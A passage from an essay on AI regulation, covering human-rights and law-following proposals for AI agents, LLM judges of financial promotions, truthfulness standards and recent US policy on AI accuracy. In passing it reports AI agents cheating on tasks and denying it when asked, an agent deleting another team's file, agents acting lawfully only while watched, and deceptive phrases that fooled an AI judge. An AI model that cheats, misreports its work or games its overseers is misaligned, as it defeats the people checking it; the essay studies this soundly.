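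Under the general version, a regulator could reject that result because real users will have the tools. But the company would not know beforehand how much testing is enough, and the regulator would need staff who understand why the tools matter. Under the middle version, independent testers would probably try the tools, and the company would at least know which dangers the testers would look for.

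The difficulty in this example is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Schuett and colleagues favour general wording partly because each developer knows best how to do this with its own models. But a developer that wants to release a model also benefits if testing misses a dangerous ability. General wording therefore makes independent testers more important, and they need enough access and time to try methods the developer did not use.

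### Principles first, rules later

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how companies comply, while governments urgently hire people who can judge the results. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Some inspectors might work permanently in the company's offices. As good practices emerge and regulators learn more, specific rules would gradually replace much of the general wording.

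Schuett and colleagues would immediately write specific rules for giving governments information about models and for handling reports of security flaws. Governments already know roughly what information they need, and software companies have established ways to handle such reports. Schuett and colleagues would also be fairly specific about labels for AI-generated content, but would keep requirements for dangerous-capability tests and training data general because the science is immature.

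The plan's most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safeguards even though they cannot yet design them. This is plausible, since an expert can often find a flaw in a safety argument without knowing how to build the system. But until governments hire such experts, a broad principle would amount to self-regulation, and simple reporting rules may achieve more.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are large enough to bear legal uncertainty, which is easier for a company worth billions than for a start-up. They would limit the scheme to frontier developers. They concede that the gap between private profit and public safety supports both the case for principles and the case for rules, because a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the wording of a rule.

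American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and turned towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the technology came from the military, whereas AI regulators know less than the companies and so have a weaker basis for starting with detailed rules.

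### Negative rights as a common floor

Schuett and colleagues write principles for companies, while Bajgar and Horenovsky want a principle that can also guide an AI system as it plans. In their example, a household robot that has to keep a house clean could succeed by keeping the inhabitants out. No legislature is likely to have written a rule against that, but people have a right to enter their own homes, so a system that recognised basic rights would drop the plan.

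The proposed foundation includes only negative rights, such as the rights to life, bodily security and property, and the right not to be tortured. Positive rights, such as a right to a pension, require someone, normally the state, to provide something. It would make little sense to require every chatbot and warehouse robot to provide pensions, but every system can have a duty not to injure people. The rights would limit how a system pursues its task, and would take priority over the task if they conflicted.

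Bajgar and Horenovsky also choose negative rights because governments already agree on many of them. Almost every country protects life and property in some form, often through criminal laws much older than the idea of human rights. Governments can support the same protection for religious, political or practical reasons without agreeing on which reason is correct. Once enough countries agreed, they could add other rights, perhaps including a right not to be lied to by AI.

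Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even authoritarian governments would not want AI systems to violate rights on their own initiative. This is probably true, but such a government might well want systems that violate rights on its orders. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave aside military and security uses, where agreement would be hardest. The existing consensus is therefore better evidence that countries could agree on safe civilian products than that they would accept limits on state power.

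### How verdicts could guide an AI system

Words like "security" are too vague to train a machine on, so Bajgar and Horenovsky count an action as respecting human rights if a designated court or similar body would judge that it does. That body would ask which rights the action affects, whether it interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. National courts would handle most enforcement, and an international agency could settle disputes between countries.

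Only a few actions would reach a court. For the rest, the system would predict the verdict before acting. It could learn from criminal cases, statutes, human feedback on imaginary plans and the more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Private companies would supply most of the other examples by imitating the official body's decisions, much as lawyers now advise clients on what a court would probably decide.

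The system would calculate an expected penalty from the probability and seriousness of violating a right. It would reject any plan whose expected penalty was above a limit and subtract smaller penalties from the reward for completing its task. The penalty for a violation should be R<sub>max</sub>/p, where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward the task can bring. The paper describes p as the probability of respecting the right, but the formula works as intended only if p is the highest acceptable probability of violating it.

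For example, suppose the largest possible reward is 100 points and the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000. The penalty is then a million points. A plan with exactly that risk has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels even the largest reward. A plan worth 100 points with half that risk has an expected value of 50, so the system would choose a safe plan worth 60 instead.

This calculation fails if the task's reward has no upper limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky also warn against training a system only on its task and then adding a separate filter for rights, because the system would have an incentive to search for plans that the filter wrongly approves. They would instead train it on the reward and the penalty together.

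The approach can handle a new kind of harm because it predicts the effect on people, whatever method the system uses. In one informal trial, Bajgar and Horenovsky asked GPT-3, an early language model, about a plan to show users conspiracy videos to make their clicks more predictable. Its answer was that this would violate freedom of thought. They present the answer only as an illustration, but it shows how a broad right might apply to a scheme that no specific rule mentions.

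### Agents that obey existing law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes work should refuse to break the law, even when their owners tell them to. This approach would use countries' existing legal systems as the foundation, rather than a new convention on AI and human rights, which could take decades to negotiate.

Earlier writers often imagined programmers translating a few statutes into computer code, which is difficult because legal language leaves so much to judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read ordinary legal texts, search for new ones and reason about them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was getting several A+ grades.

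An AI agent can understand the law and still break it. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its owner loyally and obeys the law only when that benefits the owner. Suppose a fraud would earn the owner $1 million and carry a 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is only $500,000, so a henchman would commit the fraud. A law-following agent would refuse whatever the odds. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to want henchmen, so law-following agents may not become standard without regulation.

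The proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic duties not to injure others. It does not require perfect obedience to every law. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Some workshop participants worried that this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that an agent accused of breaking the law would need at least some rights, such as a right to appeal. Victims could still sue the people responsible for the agent.

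The case is strongest for AI agents that work for governments. Today, an official who orders an illegal search needs staff to carry it out, and some may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. AI agents without those motives could remove this check. Lawsuits are a weak substitute, because officials often have legal immunity and a president may pardon them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest requiring government agencies to show that an AI agent follows the law before they use it.

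Existing law has an advantage over a new list of moral principles because elected legislatures passed much of it and courts can settle what it means. It also covers matters such as competition and financial stability, which Bajgar and Horenovsky leave to other rules. *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an earlier forum version of the idea, discusses the objection that an AI system that serves human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This objection fails for a system that serves a single owner who would profit from a crime, though it may hold for one that serves everyone's preferences.

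### When rights or laws conflict

Even a short list of rights contains conflicts. A newspaper's freedom of speech can clash with a politician's privacy, and no fixed ranking gives the correct answer every time. Courts consider how severely each option would limit each right and whether a less harmful option exists. Bajgar and Horenovsky think an AI system could learn to imitate this balancing. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, would have no exceptions.

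If the system is unsure, it should ask a person or choose an action it is confident the body would allow. Often that means doing nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid has ten seconds to cut off one district or let the whole city lose power. Either choice could endanger hospital patients, and there is no time to consult anyone. A specific emergency rule, written in advance by people who know the grid, would help more than a general right to life.

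Existing law has the same problem, and people also disagree about how to read it. Some judges follow the literal text, while others give more weight to its purpose. The developer of a law-following agent would have to choose between these methods or leave the choice to training, and the agent might then apply the resulting method millions of times. When a human judge chooses badly, the parties can usually appeal before many others suffer. An agent's developer would have to notice a pattern of bad interpretations before correcting it, so regulators would need records of how agents interpreted disputed laws.

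### Small harms to many people

Suppose a system is allowed to take any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. If it takes a million actions a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk, the rule permits every action and about ten people die annually. The expected penalty would discourage such actions but might not prevent them. The system would also need a limit on the total risk from all its actions, and someone would have to count the risk from other systems doing the same work.

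Other harms are spread across so many people that hardly any of them would sue. A pricing agent that cheats 50 million customers out of a dollar each takes $50 million. Consumer law can deal with this through group lawsuits or fines, so a law-following agent would have a clear reason not to do it. The two proposals are weaker against an agent that makes public debate slightly worse for everybody, since that agent may not violate anyone's rights or break any law.

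*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions that are harmless when people do them can be harmful when AI systems do them much faster or on a much larger scale. For example, many trading agents could learn to get around market-manipulation rules written for human traders. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that their proposal gives only limited protection against effects that spread unpredictably through society. A regulator would have to collect data on the combined effect of these actions and write a narrower rule if it found a problem.

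### Bad laws and missing laws

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal marshals to arrest people accused of escaping from slavery and made it a crime to help them. An agent that obeyed every law of the time would have refused to help anyone escape. Human rights are a better foundation in this case, because Bajgar and Horenovsky would generally give them priority over ordinary statutes. But the protection depends on which body adjudicates those rights. The US Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1859, so a system trained to predict that court's verdicts would have learned to accept it.

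Law-following AI can still be useful where some laws are unjust, as long as constitutional limits on the government remain in force. It is much more dangerous where a ruler can rewrite the constitution at will. A partial remedy is to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders without requiring them to carry out every legal one, so that their human operators could still decline to do something the law permits.

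Gaps in the law are a more common problem. Many crimes require intent, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent can intend anything. An agent might therefore do everything a human fraudster does without legally committing fraud. At the workshop, most participants favoured inferring whichever mental state best explains and predicts an agent's behaviour. Courts could use this approach without deciding whether the agent has any inner experience, but legislatures may still need to rewrite some offences. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

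AI agents that obey the law more strictly than people do can also cause trouble. Legislators often pass broad rules and expect police or regulators to enforce them selectively. If millions of agents obeyed every rarely enforced provision of a privacy law, they might block ordinary activities that legislators never meant to stop. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that perfect obedience is probably the wrong standard for many laws. But deciding which laws an agent may sometimes bend would require further rules, and democratic legislatures, not developers, should make that decision.

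### Principles that different countries could accept

A user in Brazil may ask an agent on an Irish server to collect information about somebody in Japan. Law-following AI needs a way to decide whose law applies, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an agent should follow. Under the human rights proposal, national bodies could interpret some rights differently, and a cautious system might avoid anything that any of them would forbid. The strictest country would then set the limits for everyone. For example, if one country decided that criticism of a religion violates believers' rights, the system would refuse to criticise that religion anywhere.

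In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could accept despite their different moral beliefs, since they are unlikely to agree on one true morality. One method, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to find an overlapping consensus, where people support the same principle for different reasons. A Buddhist, a Muslim and an atheist can all condemn torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Gabriel sees human rights as a promising candidate for such a consensus, and Bajgar and Horenovsky build their proposal on the same idea.

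Rawls also proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Gabriel applies it to AI. People who did not know whether they would own a powerful system or be subject to its power would have good reason to demand safety and human control. They might also want AI to benefit the worst off.

The two methods can give different answers. An overlapping consensus relies on existing agreement, so it is easier to enforce, but it may leave out people whose governments ignore them. The veil of ignorance gives those people's interests equal weight, but the result depends on how the imaginary choosers think about risk. Suppose one AI policy makes 90 percent of people 20 units better off and the other 10 percent 50 units worse off, while another makes everyone 8 units better off. The first has the higher average gain, 13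 units, but a cautious chooser would pick the second to avoid the risk of losing 50.

Existing consensus is the more practical basis for a binding international minimum, because governments have to enforce that minimum. The veil of ignorance is more useful for finding what the minimum leaves out. It could show, for example, that a proposed principle protects the owners of AI systems better than the people those systems make decisions about. Neither method specifies how an inspector should test a product, so countries would still need rules to apply whichever principles they chose.

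### Predicting a verdict and obeying it

Both proposals need AI systems that can predict what a court would decide. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a "bad man" cares about the law only as a prediction of what courts will do to him. An AI henchman could use accurate predictions to find crimes that courts would probably miss or excuse. A law-following agent needs both accurate predictions and a lasting disposition to obey the law.

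A small error rate can matter a great deal when a system searches through many plans. Suppose it considers 100 illegal plans, and its legal check has a 99 percent chance of rejecting each one. If the errors are independent, the check has a 63 percent chance of approving at least one. If the illegal plans are the most profitable, a system that picks the most profitable approved plan will probably break the law. A test on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this problem, because it would show 99 percent accuracy.

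*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, but doubts that developers can make obedience last. Agents might behave lawfully during tests and break the law once oversight weakens. The Dreadnode experiment described earlier supports this doubt, because detailed prohibitions greatly reduced cheating by AI agents, but some continued to cheat and a few cheated more. Law-following design may still be possible, since the experiment relied on instructions, which are a weaker method than training. But the results show that a developer should have to demonstrate that an agent both knows the law and obeys it when tempted to break it.

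A system trained to win favourable verdicts also has a reason to deceive the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest letting the adjudication body revise old verdicts when better tools reveal more about what happened. They also suggest choosing at random whether to carry out a plan or only show it to a future body, since a plan that was never carried out could not have influenced that body. They still regard manipulation as an open problem. Revising a verdict years later would also not undo irreversible harm.

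### Can AI judges apply a principle?

Reliable AI judges would change Kaplow's calculation. In the earlier example, a rule became cheaper than a principle after 50 cases. If AI cut the cost of judging a case under the principle from $200,000 to $30,000, the rule would become cheaper only after 900 cases. Regulators could then use broad principles for many decisions that now need detailed rules, as long as the AI's verdicts were accurate.

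Some evidence suggests that language models' judgments of what is reasonable resemble people's. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of negligence in which both human jurors and AI models gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to whether it was worth its cost. Legal scholars generally think cost should matter more, so many of them would say the models reproduced a human mistake.

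*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests whether AI judges can apply two principles of British financial regulation. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Sarkar used 168 invented promotions for cryptocurrency and similar assets to measure the judges' accuracy, their resistance to rewording, their resistance to deception, and whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

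For the deception test, Sarkar inserted phrases that made promotions look different from what they were. For example, a promotion that broke the Consumer Duty might now state that the client could afford to lose everything. The table shows the accuracy of the main judge, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, and its agreement with a judge from another developer. Agreement is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

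| | Fair, clear and not misleading | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary promotions | 96% | 74% |
| Accuracy after deceptive phrases | 92% | 27% |
| Agreement on ordinary promotions | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Agreement after deceptive phrases | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The judge did well on the principle about clear promotions but was easy to fool about customers' outcomes. This may be partly because a reader can see whether a text is clear but cannot tell from the text alone whether a client can afford a loss. A human inspector with only the same text might also believe the false statement. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against judging compliance from company documents alone, but weaker evidence about what AI judges could do with bank records or interviews.

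Sarkar attributes the low agreement to the models, not the test material. But two judges can also disagree because the cases are ambiguous, and these two already disagreed fairly often about ordinary Consumer Duty promotions. Sarkar alone assigned the correct answers, and only 28 promotions contained deceptive phrases. The main judge was also the model that wrote the promotions. The exact figures could change a good deal in a larger test with independent experts and stronger judges.

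The judge's stated confidence was also unreliable. It was off by an average of 22 to 27 percentage points, although a statistical correction based on 20 examples reduced the error to 4–10 points. Sarkar also tried a system that counted keywords and sent only uncertain cases to the AI judge. It got every deceptive promotion under the clarity principle wrong because the keyword counter assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, so none of those cases reached the judge.

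A regulator that used AI judges in this way could not rely on them to flag their own errors. Sarkar recommends periodic human review and published figures on how often each judge is deceived. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well as the uncertain ones, and compare what companies write with what they do.

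## Could truthfulness be the first principle?

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid stating falsehoods. Their proposal is the most developed case for starting AI law with one narrow norm. Its main attraction is that inspectors can check a system's statements against the facts, which makes the norm easier to enforce. The norm applies only to statements in ordinary language, and a system could almost always stay silent instead of answering.

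### Why truth and not belief

An honest system says only what it believes, so it is sure to be truthful only if its beliefs are true. Evans and colleagues call a system with true beliefs undeluded. Honesty alone makes a poor legal standard, partly because inspectors would have to find out what a system believes. A developer who wanted a system to lie could make it so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. The MASK benchmark estimated a model's beliefs from its answers when it was not pressured to lie, but a company that knew the method could train its model to repeat a falsehood in every setting. An honesty standard can also leave nobody responsible for a falsehood that comes from a large system. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be false, and a network of AI systems could do the same without any part of it being dishonest.

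An honesty rule could even reward false beliefs. Suppose training rewards a sales system for closing sales and penalises it for saying anything it does not believe. The system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the product is excellent, whether or not it is.

Evans and colleagues also reject a standard that covers only harmful falsehoods. Proving harm would require tracing what each listener did next, and some victims never learn they were deceived. Their own standard leaves out broader aims, such as never misleading anyone with true statements, because these are too vague to enforce consistently.

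### What counts as a negligent falsehood

No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators may use later evidence to judge whether a statement was false, but they judge negligence only by the information the system had or should have had when it made the statement.

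Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable AI systems, given the same information, would say something much more accurate or say they did not know. If the seller's own system set the standard, companies could escape liability by using weak systems.

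This comparison fails if every sales system has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could instead build their own benchmark systems and have them score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement would be negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems scored it below a set threshold. The benchmark would improve as AI improved, which would raise the standard without a new law.

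Serious falsehoods should count for much more than small inaccuracies. One suggested formula weights each statement by (1 − accuracy)<sup>a</sup>, where a higher a gives more weight to the worst statements. If a is 1, two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If a is 4, it takes sixteen such statements. The developer would be responsible if the system was unreliable, and whoever deployed it would be responsible if they told it to lie.

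### Checks before and after release

Evans and colleagues propose that certifiers test a system before release and that adjudicators judge complaints about what it says afterwards.

A certifier needs a large test to detect rare falsehoods. If a system states a negligent falsehood in one of every 1,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of finding none, and a test of 3,000 has a 5 percent chance. The tests must also resemble real conversations, because a system might be truthful with automated testers and lie to customers. Certifiers could also search for the worst falsehoods a system can produce. Perfection is probably unattainable, so Evans and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. Testers would find a mistake, ask follow-up questions and see whether the system corrected itself.

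Adjudicators would review real conversations, so they could find failures that certifiers missed. They would need records of what the system said and the power to impose penalties. Software could handle most complaints at low cost by predicting what a full investigation would conclude, and expert panels could investigate the difficult ones.

Certification and adjudication each have weaknesses. A certifier may reject an unfamiliar design only because nobody knows how to test it, and must also check that the company releases the same system it submitted. Adjudication requires companies to keep records of private conversations, and a biased adjudicator could censor individual claims.

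### How truthfulness compares with other aims

Evans and colleagues compare truthfulness with transparency, explainability and alignment, three other goals of AI research. People can understand the inner workings of a transparent system. An explainable system's decisions come with reasons that people can follow. An aligned system has the same goals as the person it works for. Their comparison also covers the risk of a "treacherous turn", where an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue different goals.

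| | Transparent | Explainable | Aligned | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the risk of a treacherous turn | Reduces it | Reduces it | Eliminates it | Reduces it |
| Evaluators compare behaviour with the outside world | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluators judge internal goals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simple systems can have the property | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People broadly agree on what it means | No | No | No | Perhaps |

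Alignment would do the most for safety, but truthfulness is easier to turn into law. Whether a statement about a drug's dose is true doesn't depend on who reads it, whereas an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a patient.

Truthfulness also doesn't rule out many kinds of harm. A truthful system could still steal money to increase its owner's bank balance. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system whether it would ever knowingly do something its owner would disapprove of. But checking the answer would require understanding the system's internal workings, and they chose truthfulness over honesty to avoid that difficulty. Truthfulness is therefore hardest to verify on the questions where it would most help prevent a catastrophe.

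### Are statements still easier to monitor than actions?

A safety law has to cover anything an AI system might do. Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that statements are easier to monitor than other actions. People are slow to learn new languages, so an AI system has to address them in one they already know. Simple software could find the text in a system's output, identify its topic and compare some claims with Wikipedia. Paid members of the public could check other claims that needed little context. A system that runs a power grid or a newsfeed for a billion people might act in ways that no human could follow, and monitoring it might require an equally sophisticated system.

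AI agents have narrowed this difference. They do much of their work by writing code and commands, which leave a record that companies can now use advanced models to read. But a record does not make misconduct obvious. The Dreadnode audit described earlier found far more cheating than previous audits of other models and tasks.

Some statements have become harder to check since Evans and colleagues wrote. They could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. They warned that evaluators who understood less than the system would have to penalise claims they could not verify or accept them on trust. AI systems now produce research that few people can assess. Computers cannot check a forecast of a new tax's effects the way they can check a formal proof.

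The argument is strongest for what agents report about their own work. If an agent says that it ran all the tests and they passed, an adjudicator can check this against the log. Most of the models that AISI caught cheating did not admit it when asked. An adjudicator could prove an outright denial false without deciding whether the agent's other actions were all safe.

But an agent can also cause damage without saying anything, like the one in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file. Claiming to have removed only unused files would have been a negligent falsehood, but the agent complied with the truthfulness standard because it said nothing. Although statements about ordinary facts are still easier to monitor than most actions, this is no longer a good reason to regulate what AI systems say before regulating what they do.

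### Three answers from a sales assistant

Suppose a shop's AI assistant sells water filters. A lab report in its files shows that one filter removes 99 percent of chlorine but only 40 percent of lead. A customer with old lead pipes asks whether that filter will make the water safe.

| The assistant's answer | Result under the standard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| "It removes 99 percent of lead." | Forbidden, because comparable systems with the same report would not say this | An adjudicator needs access to the report |
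| "Laboratory tests show that it removes 99 percent of chlorine." | Allowed, because it is true | The customer may assume that it removes lead equally well |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it removes most of the lead." | Probably allowed, or at most a minor violation | The customer may treat a guess as expert advice |

If the manufacturer had falsified the report, the assistant would not have been negligent in making the false claim about lead, and the manufacturer would be to blame.

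Evans and colleagues hope that customers can deal with misleading true claims by asking more questions, such as "Would an independent expert say that you have misled me?" A truthful assistant would have to say yes, admit that it did not know, or refuse to answer, which should make the customer suspicious. This works only if the customer thinks to ask. Existing American consumer law is broader. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* explains that illegal deception includes an omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect a purchase. The answer about chlorine could therefore be illegal even though it is entirely true.

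The hedged answer is harder to judge. Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. A system could even say that the Earth is flat, as long as it admitted that almost every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular ideas that may turn out to be right. But the assistant has the report, so its uncertainty is probably fake. "I'm not certain" is a claim about the assistant itself, and evaluators cannot yet check such claims directly. A stricter standard could require the assistant to accompany its opinion with the best available evidence, which here is the 40 percent figure.

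### Could a truthfulness standard do net harm?

Some critics think any standard introduced soon would do more harm than good. If the law forbids false statements but companies still train assistants to maximise sales, the assistants may mislead people in other ways. Customers may also become less careful if they know an assistant is certified.

For example, suppose that without a standard the assistant lies to 1,000 customers and 30 percent believe it, so it misleads 300. With a standard, it switches to misleading true statements, and 50 percent of the customers who hear one draw the wrong conclusion because they trust the assistant more. If it can find such a statement for every customer, it misleads 500. The standard reduces the number misled only if the assistant can find such statements for fewer than 600 customers.

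Given this objection, counting falsehoods is not enough, but that doesn't mean harm is likely. Misleading true statements may be harder to find or less persuasive than lies, and consumer law would still apply to them. A regulator could test this by comparing what customers believe after talking to certified and uncertified assistants. If both groups were equally misinformed, the certificate would be useless or even harmful.

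Another objection is that evaluators can only reward statements that seem true to them. Where almost everybody shares a mistake, a company would do better to repeat it than to correct it. Evans and colleagues accept that every method of evaluation will produce errors. They would treat many verdicts as provisional, publish the reasoning and reconsider them when new evidence appears. A system could also disagree with its evaluators by adding caveats, but it could still be penalised for confidently stating a truth they did not yet accept.

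Penalties are also hard to set without considering harm. A fine of $1 million would be far too large for a wrong train time but too small to deter a lie that earned a company $5 million. A legislature could link the fine to the company's revenue from the product, which is easier to measure than the harm to each customer.

Evans and colleagues expect some rules on AI falsehoods to emerge anyway, perhaps in a hurry after a scandal, so the alternative to a carefully designed standard may be a badly designed one. But they warn that drawing attention to the subject could encourage careless or ill-intentioned people to act. They recommend trials of certification and adjudication, and do not claim to know exactly where the law should draw the line. Their argument therefore supports early experiments more strongly than an immediate law covering all AI speech.

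### Who decides what is true?

Politicians have a reason to influence any body that decides which AI statements are true. Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges. Their biased rulings might last as precedents, and also through the AI systems they had approved if later judges relied on those systems.

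To prevent this, Evans and colleagues would have adjudicators rely on outside evidence instead of precedent. They would treat a ban on stating any opinion, even with many caveats, as a warning sign. They also suggest using several evaluation bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia. Having several makes it harder for one group to control them all, but gives that group more chances to capture at least one.

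This worry was tested in July 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles". One, "truth-seeking", resembles the proposal by Evans and colleagues and requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (Federal Register, 2025). The other, "ideological neutrality", forbids manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

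The order's only example of dogma in that passage is a set of ideas the president opposes. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. But the order applies only to government purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), required agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 so that contracts would include the principles and staff could report answers that violated them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave instructions to the department's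 own contracting officers in May. Staff reports are a simple form of adjudication, but agencies run the process themselves, under principles set by the president.

### The dispute over state laws

A second executive order, in December 2025, went further and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when its powers override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI Act, a law against discrimination by AI systems that the state has since revised.

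The FTC responded in July 2026 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), open to public comment until the end of that month. The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another objective is likely to deceive them. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law appeared to force companies to alter answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

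The FTC's theory differs from the Truthful AI proposal by Evans and colleagues because it depends on the company's purpose. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the theory targets companies that intentionally steer answers. It would not cover a chatbot that accidentally invents a court case, but the Truthful AI proposal could treat that as a negligent falsehood. A clear disclaimer might also satisfy the FTC, but it would not excuse a confident false claim under the Truthful AI proposal.

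The proposal also stretches the idea of truth. Suppose an employer's software scores job applicants by how closely they resemble its past staff, most of whom were men. A score of 62 is the result of a formula, not a fact about the applicant, so correcting the formula for sex does not make a true score false. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) made the related point that AI models are not inherently unbiased. The law firm ZwillGen also argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

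Other critics question the government's authority. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, knows of no state AI law that would be impossible to obey along with the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* describes the proposal as aggressive about deception but says it contains no serious argument for overriding state laws.

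The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only be guidance, and courts would still have to decide whether federal law overrides a particular state law.

These events support the worry about capture. Within five years of the Truthful AI paper, a government was using the language of truth to pursue a partisan aim. But rejecting a truthfulness law would not have prevented this, because the FTC relied on a general ban on deception decades older than modern AI. A standard limited to facts that outsiders can check, with adjudicators independent of the executive, would leave less room for political interference. It could cover a product's features or an agent's report of its own work, and exclude contested political questions.

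### What chatbot laws require

Most laws written specifically about deception by chatbots concern whether the user is talking to a machine, which is easy to check. This matters, as Evans and colleagues saw, because if AI systems had to meet a higher standard of truthfulness than people, a lying system could avoid it by posing as a person.

| Law | In force since | Main disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|
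| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, amended in 2025 | A business must disclose its use of AI if a customer clearly asks; licensed professionals must volunteer this in high-risk interactions |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A business must tell consumers who might otherwise mistake its chatbot for a person |
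| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | An operator must notify users at the start and at least every three hours of continued use |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | An operator must notify users who might be misled, and remind known minors every three hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

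A company could comply with all of these duties and still use a chatbot that makes false claims about lead to sell water filters. A few laws go a little further. Since January 2026, California has also forbidden AI systems to imply that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. The EU AI Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator therefore has to assess the kind of consequences that Evans and colleagues wanted to leave out.

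For most other falsehoods, people have to rely on general law. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he had faced accusations of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of its warnings about errors and because the host had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by contrast, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which is close to the idea of a negligent falsehood, and it did not need to decide what the chatbot believed. The passenger received about 812 Canadian dollars. Few people will go to a tribunal over so small a sum, so a public adjudicator would be most useful when a chatbot repeats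 the same small falsehood to thousands of customers.

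## Should preventing catastrophe come before present harms?

The passenger in the Air Canada case recovered his money because a tribunal could make the airline pay. People can still seek a similar remedy for most harms from AI. But if nobody could stop or change the most powerful AI systems, a tribunal's orders would have no effect on them. Supporters of human control therefore want it to be the foundation of AI law. Critics reply that AI systems already unfairly deny people loans, benefits and jobs, and that a law designed around a disaster that may never come will neglect those people.

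### Why control might come first

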